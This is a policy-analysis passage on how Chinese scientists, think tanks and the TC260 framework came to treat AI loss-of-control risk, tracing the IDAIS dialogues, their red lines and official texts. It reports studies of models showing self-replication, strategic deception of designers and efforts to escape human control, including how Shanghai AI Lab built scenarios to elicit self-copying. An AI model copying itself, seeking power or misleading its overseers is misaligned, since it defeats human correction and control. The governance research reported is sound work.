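Zeng Yi (曾毅), the lead drafter of the 2019 Beijing principles, later joined the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. He also leads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, which several city government bureaus set up in September 2024. Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤), a former president of Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He has called it "crucial" for governments and companies to invest heavily in frontier AI safety.

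Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a Peking University professor, was dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute, when it brought Chinese and Western scientists together for a full day on frontier AI safety in June 2023. Sheehan lists the academy's dean among the senior figures who voiced safety concerns that year. Huang may have had more influence by hosting other scientists than through his own arguments.

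These positions matter more in China than they would in the United States. Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate the American debate on AI policy, whereas Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to do so. Academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when developing policy.

### The joint texts of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not describe how extinction might happen or propose any particular law. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng Yi signed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the statement as part of a longer development that began in the late 2010s with the concerns of a small group of Chinese scientists.

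That October, Yao and Xue Lan made a fuller argument in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which they co-wrote with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two Turing Award winners whose research underlies modern AI. The paper warned that unchecked progress could end in large-scale loss of life and the "marginalization or extinction of humanity". It set out areas of technical research and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

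The paper later appeared in the journal *Science*. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published an article about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, the article cited the paper and covered the risk that agents might deceive people, get around safety measures and escape human control. The citation is better evidence of influence than similar wording would be, but it shows influence on a news agency, which does not write technical guidance or regulations.

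### Xi's letter to Yao

On 11 June 2024 Xi Jinping replied to a letter from Yao, who had been teaching at Tsinghua for twenty years. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reported that Xi praised Yao's dedication and encouraged him to contribute more to training talent and to scientific innovation. In the Chinese text, which is only a few sentences long, Xi commended Yao for turning love of country into service to it and hoped he would help China achieve a high level of self-reliance in science and technology.

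Xi does not mention AI or safety in the letter, so it is no evidence that he shared Yao's fears or had read the joint paper. It does show that Yao remained in high favour eight months after warning of human extinction alongside foreign scientists, and three months after signing a list of AI red lines in Beijing. That could somewhat reassure a scientist deciding whether to speak about the subject. But Xi said he valued Yao for the students he trained and his contribution to national strength.

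### Five dialogues, 2023 to 2026

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Each meeting has ended in a joint statement. No participant can bind a government, and the companies whose staff signed did not commit to any concrete measure.

The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by Russell's research centre at Berkeley, includes the meeting's statement in English and Chinese. The signatories, among them Zeng Yi and BAAI's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether". They asked governments to require registration of models above a certain capability,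 monitor large data centres and have independent auditors examine frontier developers. They also wanted red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of every copy of a system that crossed them.

In the English version, the signatories believed that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese version has *jiang* (将), "will". For escaping control, the Chinese version uses the phrase "completely break away from human control" (完全脱离人类的控制). So in 2023 the best-known Chinese scientists in this debate described loss of control without using *shikong*, which later became the standard term in official texts.

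The second dialogue took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, with BAAI as partner. The Chinese signatories now included Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, as well as Xue Lan, Huang Tiejun, and senior figures from the AI company Zhipu and from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) they agreed on five things that no AI system should do:

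- **Autonomous replication or improvement:** copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power seeking:** take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- **Assisting weapon development:** substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
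- **Cyberattacks:** autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

The signatories wanted developers to have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They proposed that governments register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability, and that countries whose rules fell short of a global standard lose access to world markets for their AI. The market restriction was a bold proposal for a meeting in Beijing, since Chinese diplomats were complaining at the time about trade barriers in technology.

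On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name or quote the officials, and guests at such a meeting would probably have been polite whatever they thought of the list.

Six months later the group met in Venice, from 5 to 8 September 2024, and discussed how governments could enforce such limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below a threshold, but developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that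 the system's design was safe. The signatories also proposed an international body for national safety authorities and funds for research into how states could check each other's claims. They asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI.

The Venice statement's phrase for AI safety, a global public good, was already in use in China. Shanghai AI Lab and a group of policy advisers had used it in a report released at the World AI Conference two months earlier, and the Ditchley statement had used it before that. Premier Li Qiang used similar words at the 2025 conference, but he wanted AI itself to be an international public good, meaning that developing countries should have access to it.

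The Shanghai dialogue took place from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before that conference. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They asked for mandatory safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. Two staff members of the industry ministry's academy, CAICT, signed. One of them, Wei Kai, headed CAICT's AI institute and was deputy director of Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing.

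Scientists had unusually good access to officials that week. Hinton, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Hinton also met a vice minister of science and technology and told him that AI "must remain under human control". Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised loss of control in both meetings, since he spoke about it so much in public, but the official summaries do not specify which dangers the participants discussed. Concordia AI is an interested party, because its chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

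The emphasis had shifted by the fifth dialogue, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, to people using AI to attack others, which is the main subject of its statement. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories expected non-state actors with minimal capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and thought that some damage was now likely. They proposed capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, to be set down in a "legal compact" instead of voluntary promises. They also wanted order screening to be mandatory for companies that make DNA and other genetic material.

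Loss of control, *shikong* in the official Chinese translation, appears only near the end, as one of the later risks that the trouble in cyberspace should warn people about. The signatories gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination, a month before Trump's visit to Beijing put AI talks on the two governments' agenda. The change of emphasis also brought the scientists closer to a subject that Chinese diplomats had been raising since 2023, the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. The scientists may have chosen this subject because the threat had become urgent, because governments were more likely to act on it, or both.

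### Which texts the dialogues could have influenced

Setting the meetings beside the official texts narrows the possibilities considerably.

| Dialogue | Official text close to it in time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023; statement published 31 October | Global AI Governance Initiative, 18 October 2023 | Statement came 13 days after the text |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | About four months before the text |
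| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Framework 1.0, 9 September 2024 | Six months before the text |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Framework 1.0, 9 September 2024 | One day before the text |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan, late July 2025 | A few days before the text |
| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Xi's speech at WAIC, 17 July 2026 | Three months before the text |

The dialogues came too late to have produced the demand for human control or the term "loss-of-control risk". Both had been in official texts since 2021, and Xi presented the demand in the Initiative before the Ditchley statement came out. Ambassador Zhang Jun's UN speech also came three months before the first dialogue. Individual scientists may still have influenced him, since he spoke at the same briefing as Zeng Yi and after the extinction statement came out.

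The Venice meeting could not have been a source for Framework 1.0, the first edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the framework, a long classification of risks and remedies, the day after the meeting ended, so it must have finished drafting earlier. The same reasoning applies to the Shanghai dialogue and the Action Plan. When two texts with similar themes come out within days of each other, their writers had most likely been following the same debate for months.

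Of the dialogues, the Beijing meeting is the most likely to have influenced official documents. It was held in the capital with officials present, and drafters had time afterward to use its list of red lines. Framework 1.0 describes dangers that match red lines on the list. The decision of the Party's Third Plenum in July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety but described no such dangers.

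Xi's 2026 speech is weak evidence of the scientists' influence. DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, identifies it as his first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI. The speech came nearly three years after the Ditchley meeting, and by then Xi's speechwriters could have taken the wording from TC260, whose Framework had described AI becoming uncontrollable almost two years earlier.

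### The red lines beside Framework 1.0

The official English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists AI becoming uncontrollable in the future as the last of its ethical risks. It describes a risk of AI acquiring external resources on its own, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese original is more cautious, and a closer translation in China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) keeps the qualification that such a development is "not ruled out".

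Self-replication and the pursuit of power are on both lists. Elsewhere in the Framework, TC260 warns that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design and obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and could help people build cyber weapons. These warnings roughly match two more of the red lines. TC260 also recommended registering AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. This may be the most interesting resemblance, because the scientists had asked for registration by threshold at both Ditchley and Beijing. But China already had an algorithm registry, and TC260 could have arrived at the idea by extending it.

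The loss-of-control sentence leaves out self-improvement, which was central to Gao's 2021 argument and part of the first red line. It also omits deception of designers and regulators, the most distinctive item on the Beijing list. TC260 added self-awareness, which is not among the red lines. A system would not need to be conscious to copy itself or gather resources, so this addition suggests that the drafters also drew on other material, or perhaps on popular ideas about dangerous machines.

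The two texts also differ in purpose. The scientists proposed prohibitions and wanted developers to have to prove compliance, while TC260 described a possible future. Concordia AI found that TC260's technical remedies largely lacked measures aimed at frontier risks. If the drafters had adopted the Beijing statement as a whole, they would probably have included at least a test for self-replication.

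Shared wording is only circumstantial evidence because the terms were not unique to the dialogues. AI researchers were writing about self-replication and power seeking well before March 2024, and TC260's experts, who had followed foreign work on AI ethics since at least 2019, would have come across both. The Framework's opening paragraph describes the document as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention any dialogue between scientists. A drafter's account of how the sentence was written, a citation, or an unusual phrase found only in the two texts would be much stronger evidence.

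The scientists and the officials were also overlapping groups. Xue Lan helped write official norms before he joined the dialogues, and Wei Kai signed the Shanghai statement while working for a ministry's academy. Such people could carry ideas in either direction, even if no single meeting made much difference.

### Doubters and the student survey

Senior Chinese scientists disagree about how urgent the danger is. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao Wen described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab, argued that research should urgently shift towards safety. Gao's position is consistent with his 2021 paper, since he could still expect catastrophe if AGI came without safeguards. But an official who heard both sides could reasonably conclude that there was plenty of time. Gao is not listed among the signatories of the first four dialogues.

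Zheng Nanning (郑南宁), a computer scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, was closer to Yao's position. In a speech that July, he said that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Only one slide of his talk dealt with safety and governance.

The spending targets have not had much success either. The scientists at Ditchley and Beijing asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety, but Zhang Hongjiang, who signed both statements, proposed 10 or 15 per cent when speaking for himself in March 2024. He gave the possibility of human extinction as a reason to spend that much. In the same month, China's main fund for natural science announced 31 grants for research on AI methods, most worth 800,000 yuan (about $110,000). Concordia AI found that the safety topics were much the same as in earlier years, with an emphasis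 on poisoned data and other attacks on models and little on alignment.

A minority of students at the same universities feared that AI would cause extinction. From 18 to 20 April 2024, five weeks after the Beijing dialogue, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. They recruited respondents through online forums open only to current students and paid each of them between 3 and 20 yuan (Corvino and Li 2024, *Survey*). They took many of the questions from American polls to compare the answers.

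| Question | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7.5% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17.3% | 63.7% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 32.6% |
| Support a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems | 35.2% | 43.3% |
| AI will be developed safely without US–China cooperation | 25.7% | 60.7% |

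Students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Tsinghua students were less likely than Peking University students to expect AI to surpass human intelligence, even though Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin all work at Tsinghua.

Some of these results resemble American ones. American adults also put AI last when the research group Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question about extinction. The contrast is clearer on a pause, which 51 per cent of Americans supported in that group's poll. Existential risk also did better when students compared only the dangers of AI with one another, receiving the second-highest number of first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

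Corvino and Li caution that students at two elite universities cannot represent the Chinese public. Their respondents chose to take part and had to give the researchers an account name on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to be paid. This matters most for the questions on regulation and cooperation with the United States, where the popular answer was also the government's preferred one. Students had less reason to guess what officials wanted to hear about extinction. Most wanted the government to regulate AI but did not believe that AI threatened humanity, and they most often ranked surveillance as the top danger.

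## Think tanks, laboratories and legal drafters

Research academies, laboratories and law professors do much of the preparatory work on China's AI rules. They prepare reports for ministries, test companies' models, sit on the committees that write standards, and explain new rules after they are published. Several of the scientists who signed the joint statements work in these bodies, so they can reach official drafters more directly than they could through an international meeting.

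A regulation on ethics review shows how ministries and experts divide the work. On 2 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other institutions required universities, research institutes and companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they go ahead. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, CAICT and a second body under the ministry then announced plans for supporting standards on subjects such as risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need. These standards will largely determine what a company must do to comply. CAICT also said it would explore setting up its own review centre.

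Legal scholars advise on rules before publication and comment on them afterwards. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes Zhang Linghan (张凌寒), a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, as an active contributor to the government's consultations on AI. It also published her analysis of a new rule on AI-generated content. Such commentary is not binding, but it can help a company interpret a vague clause.

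### CAICT and its tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, helps to set national standards, runs safety evaluations and organises companies' safety pledges. Its governance report for 2025 had four authors, who came from CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, according to *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI. The report lists failures of value alignment among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models. But its preface presents safety mainly as something industry needs in order to grow, a "safety core" inside the "flywheel" of development.

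In April 2024 CAICT launched a safety benchmark for Chinese models. Its first version tested for an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", which is fairly close to testing for loss of control. An update in May 2025 covered only hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Jeffrey Ding took this to mean that CAICT had narrowed its scope, but corrected himself in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, as he had missed a detailed set of tests on models that write code.

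Those tests, from July 2025, covered 15 open-source models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek. CAICT rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. In a separate test with the financial technology company Ant Group, CAICT found sensitive material in 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model and called this a new type of content security risk. CAICT's testing for *anquan* therefore covers both cyberattacks and unwelcome content.

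Companies register for the tests, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises the results. But it has anonymised most of the results in its reports, so outsiders often cannot tell which model did badly.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, builds models and studies their dangers. In 2024, TC260 had mentioned self-replication as a future possibility. A year later, the laboratory's researchers were measuring it in 21 existing models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. They built two situations in which an AI agent might decide to copy itself, one with a sudden spike in the load on its system and the other with a cut in the resources it was running on. They divided the behaviour into four stages, in which the agent recognises that its situation calls for action, forms an intention to replicate, produces a copy, and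 checks that the copy has achieved its purpose.

More than half of the models showed a tendency towards what the researchers called "uncontrolled self-replication". The researchers had designed the situations so that copying would be useful, so the result does not show how often an agent would copy itself in ordinary use. Still, a state-backed laboratory was now treating one of the scientists' red lines as something it could measure in current systems.

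In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a guide for developers of general-purpose models that is separate from TC260's Framework. It sets two kinds of threshold, a yellow line that gives early warning that a model is approaching dangerous capability and a red line that marks an unacceptable risk. Developers may deploy a model below the yellow line normally, with continued monitoring. Between the two lines, they should strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment. Beyond the red line, they should suspend deployment, development or both.

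Assessors classify a model by considering the setting in which people will use it, the source of the threat and the capability that would make the harm possible. The source is a person in cases of misuse, but it can be the model itself in cases of loss of control. This design resembles the early-warning thresholds that scientists proposed in Venice the previous September.

The laboratory tested recent models against these lines in a companion report and found that none crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models were also in it for self-replication and for strategic deception. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

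Those results are for models from mid-2025. Concordia AI, which runs its own monitoring platform, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The framework has no legal force, so developers are not required to stop at a red line.

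Concordia AI takes part in these events and is also the main English-language source on them. It wrote the risk framework with the laboratory, holds a safety forum at WAIC and had joined TC260's new working group on AI safety by spring 2026. It also publishes the newsletter and the annual reports through which many foreigners learn what Chinese experts and officials have written. Because the newsletter is about AI safety, it covers the articles that mention the subject, and a reader could easily overestimate how much of the Chinese debate concerns frontier risk.

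Concordia AI's interpretations can also be generous. Its *AI Safety in China #20* suggests that a minister's use of "safe, reliable and controllable" showed concern about loss of control, but the State Council had been using that phrase since 2017. Concordia AI does regularly report findings that do not help its cause, including CAICT's low ranking of loss-of-control risk. Independent checks are scarce because the field is small. Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng and the Carnegie Endowment's Scott Singer, who have written much of the English-language analysis, are both listed as contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

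### Tsinghua and the making of CnAISDA

Tsinghua University's policy institutes specialise in dealing with foreigners. Xue Lan leads the Institute for AI International Governance, which makes recommendations on Chinese rules and holds international conferences that discuss frontier risks. He was also the lead drafter of the 2024 report that called AI safety a global public good. Fu Ying leads CISS, the security centre that published Li Qiang's definition of loss of control and has long held a dialogue with American think tanks. At the end of July 2026, the Party newspaper People's Daily published an interview with Xue about the risks of AI. Pekingnology translated it as the Chinese and American governments prepared for talks on those risks.

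Tsinghua is also the centre of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which lists an address and telephone number on its campus. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's history using dozens of interviews and many Chinese documents. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Several Chinese experts wanted a counterpart, and some said so at a BAAI conference in June 2024.

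The next month, the Third Plenum called for AI safety oversight, which encouraged them. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. That September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is a literal translation of the Chinese name under which CnAISDA was presented in February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

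CnAISDA is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and CCID, the industry ministry's other think tank. Its leading experts include Yao, Xue and Zeng. Singer and colleagues argue that forming a network spared the government from choosing between rival institutions. They found CCID the most surprising member because it had little connection to AI, and suggest it might be there to provide administrative support or represent industrial development.

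The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. The document it distributed in Paris also differs between the two languages. The English version calls for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's survival, while the Chinese version calls for early warning (预警) about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. Both versions name the danger in stronger terms than China's diplomatic texts had used up to that point.

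Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. Its website was only in English. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself, although some members did, and it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which department had given it. They judged that the experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government probably backed the association mostly to take part in international discussions.

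They expected the World AI Conference that July to be an early test of CnAISDA's influence at home, and the outcome was mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI. But the conference's Action Plan did not mention loss of control.

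### Security researchers

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a leading national security think tank, widely reported to belong to the Ministry of State Security. Li Yan (李艳), who directs its institute for technology and cyber security, named two global dangers in an interview that Concordia AI summarised in late 2025: loss of control over advanced AI systems that teach themselves, and uncertainty about technology that could lead great powers to misjudge each other and slide into confrontation. Most of the interview was about American hostility, including what Li described as the use of ideologically tinted AI models in cognitive warfare. So people who are deeply suspicious of the United States can share the scientists' concern about loss of control, and they may see American conduct as part of the danger.

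On 5 February 2025, days before CnAISDA's launch, Lu Chuanying (鲁传颖), an international relations scholar at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued in a Party-run journal that the existential risks of AI belonged on the national security agenda. Lu also argued that China needed an institution to coordinate government, industry and researchers, perhaps modelled on the American safety institute.

The science ministry's think tank, CASTED, has concentrated on biological risks. In March 2025 its researchers warned that people could use AI to design toxins or optimise the spread of a pathogen, and proposed a register of institutions and staff that work with dual-use technologies. Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, compared an AI accident to the Chernobyl disaster and called for safety thresholds and worst-case planning.

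These communities overlap. CICIR, CAICT and the police university supplied experts for China Daily's *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024), as did academies and universities in several cities. A shared vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that these institutions reached the same conclusion independently.

### How urgent is loss of control?

In November 2025, two reports by expert bodies with close ties to the state gave the risk very different prominence. CAICT published one of them, a 58-page study of AI safety, on 24 November. According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

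| Priority | Example | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Risks already visible in current systems | High | High | Not specified |
| Medium | Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High |
| Medium-low | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low |
| Low | Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

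CAICT accepted that loss of control would be extremely harmful and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. It ranked the risk below chatbot data leaks because it thought loss of control was unlikely to happen soon. The scheme arguably counts this low likelihood twice, since the danger seems remote largely because the technology is immature. It also gives no extra weight to harm that people could not reverse. Someone who did give it extra weight could accept all of CAICT's grades and still rank loss of control near the top.

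The report's evidence on frontier risks was thin. CAICT divided them into "alignment resistance" and self-awareness, and illustrated self-awareness with AI agents that conversed in a non-human language. Programs often exchange data in formats that people cannot read, so the example is little evidence of self-awareness. CAICT had stronger evidence on coding models, which it had tested itself.

The other report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, came out on 8 November at the World Internet Conference, an annual forum that the CAC organises in Wuzhen. According to China Daily (2025), Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, led the work. The report warned of potential threats to "strategic security, international peace, and even human survival". Its first recommendation on major risks was a consensus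 on preventing AI from "running out of human control". It also called for governments to be able to act together in an emergency by suspending hazardous research, restricting flows of money and technology, or halting a deployment.

Much of what Zeng and colleagues proposed under the heading of control concerns misuse, such as requirements for AI in nuclear, biological, chemical and missile applications and better tracing of AI's final uses. *Shikong* has the same double meaning in the Tsinghua glossary. They also wrote at length about the gap between rich and poor countries and criticised export controls, so the report fits well with Chinese diplomacy.

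The report's listed contributors include two CAICT employees, Guo Sumin and Hu Naying, as well as Zhang Linghan, Qiao Yu of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and staff of Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. Contributors may only have commented on a draft, so being listed does not prove that they agreed with every sentence. Still, CAICT had people involved in both documents within about two weeks. CAICT and the conference experts both considered the potential harm very great but disagreed on how much to do about it now, probably in part because they had different aims. CAICT was advising on which problems to deal with first, while the experts were proposing an international system for the worst cases.

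The report may reach China's main AI regulator through its connection to the CAC. But political leaders at the conference showed little interest. Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety.

### Expert drafts of an AI law

China's State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but the national legislature has since treated it as less urgent. In the meantime, scholars have written unofficial drafts. A group led by Zhou Hui (周辉) at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has produced three versions since August 2023, all requiring licences for high-risk applications. The March 2025 version added protection for whistleblowers who report potential major harms or falsified security assessments. It would forbid retaliation and require companies and the central government to set up reporting channels.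 This could matter for frontier models because dangerous behaviour may first appear inside a company, where the existing generative AI rules do not apply.

Zhou made a bolder proposal in a later essay, citing scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He wanted the State Council to have explicit authority to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He called this a legal "safety valve" and insisted on strict criteria for using it. Zhou sees this power as a step to take after a general AI law has passed, and he acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law.

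Zhang Linghan led a second group of drafters. She and Zhou wrote an article in *Science* with colleagues, including employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They praised the exemptions for research and open-source models in Chinese rules as helpful to innovation, but suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because people might misuse open ones in extreme ways. They also urged developers to provide better evidence of their safety measures. Zhang Linghan defended small, targeted rules in a *China Daily* commentary as a step toward a more comprehensive law.

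Scholars at Nanjing University released a third draft on 9 April 2026. At 13 pages, it is less than half as long as the others and leaves most details to later regulations. Its list of high-risk activities includes systems that could cause systemic risk through their capabilities for automated decisions, "social mobilization" or spreading across borders. Regulators could apply that clause to a frontier model, but its wording reflects concern about public order as much as about machines. That month, according to Concordia AI, state media published two articles opposing a unified AI law, one on the grounds that "conditions are not ripe".

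### Shared authors and influence on policy

Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that CnAISDA had not yet turned its international role into substantive safety policy at home, particularly on rigorous testing of frontier models. The wider expert debate may still have influenced policy, because Xue Lan and a number of others have both taken part in it and worked on policy. Xu Ye, who co-wrote CASTED's article on AI and biology, had helped draft the 2017 Plan and several Five-Year Plans. CAICT staff wrote its governance report with officials from two ministries.

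But shared authorship only shows that ideas could have passed between experts and drafters, in either direction. A text that changed after experts intervened would be stronger evidence. The clearest example is the generative AI measures of 2023, which experts helped to amend, as Zhang Linghan explained in an interview recommended by ChinAI. Singer and colleagues note that the final version was less restrictive than the draft and gave equal emphasis to development and *anquan*.

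Experts also seem to have influenced how officials interpret Party decisions. The Third Plenum did not specify which AI risks it meant. Afterwards, a senior official in Jiangsu province wrote in People's Daily that its goal called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on the controllability of large general-purpose models. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual scientists and companies. If so, experts will find it easier to add a danger to the list of official concerns than to slow a model's development. According to Zhang, the current rules do not require regular adversarial testing of frontier models, and safety depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

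## The TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework in three editions

Experts from laboratories, universities and companies also help write the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024. The framework describes in more detail than China's diplomatic texts how AI might escape human control, and readers can compare how its three editions treat this danger.

### Drafting and release

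The CAC guides the drafting, and TC260 releases each edition during National Cybersecurity Week, the CAC's annual public awareness campaign. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. TC260 presented version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 at that year's opening ceremony in Jinan.

The named organisers changed between 2.0 and 3.0. CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write 2.0, according to the CAC announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The official notice of 3.0, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a state research institute, and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre. It adds that other institutions took part, so CNCERT/CC may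 still have been involved.

The acknowledgements in 2.0 cover a wider group. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found that they include the most influential technical organisations close to the government, leading laboratories and universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The companies sell products the framework covers, so they have a reason to keep its recommendations workable.

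The Framework is not binding, but it carries more weight than an ordinary technical paper. State media attribute it to the Chinese government as a whole, as *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) did for 2.0. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when overseeing AI products. Geopolitechs argued in 2025 that the CAC had become cautious about new binding rules after its generative AI measures and was using these annual updates to stay influential.

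Each edition has an official English translation, although Sheehan and Singer think TC260 writes mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The document has also grown. In the English text of 1.0, the last set of guidelines appears on page 26, while the English half of 3.0 fills about 80 pages.

### How a risk leads to a measure

The AI Safety Governance Framework describes its method as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. It sorts risks into classes, proposes technical countermeasures for each class that developers and operators would carry out, and adds governance measures such as registration, labelling and testing according to risk.

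Version 1.0 listed 13 inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology itself, and 13 application risks, which arise when people use it. In 2.0, TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, for wider effects on society, including lost jobs, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots. The 2024 text of 1.0 has only the first two classes, although Geopolitechs credits it with all three.

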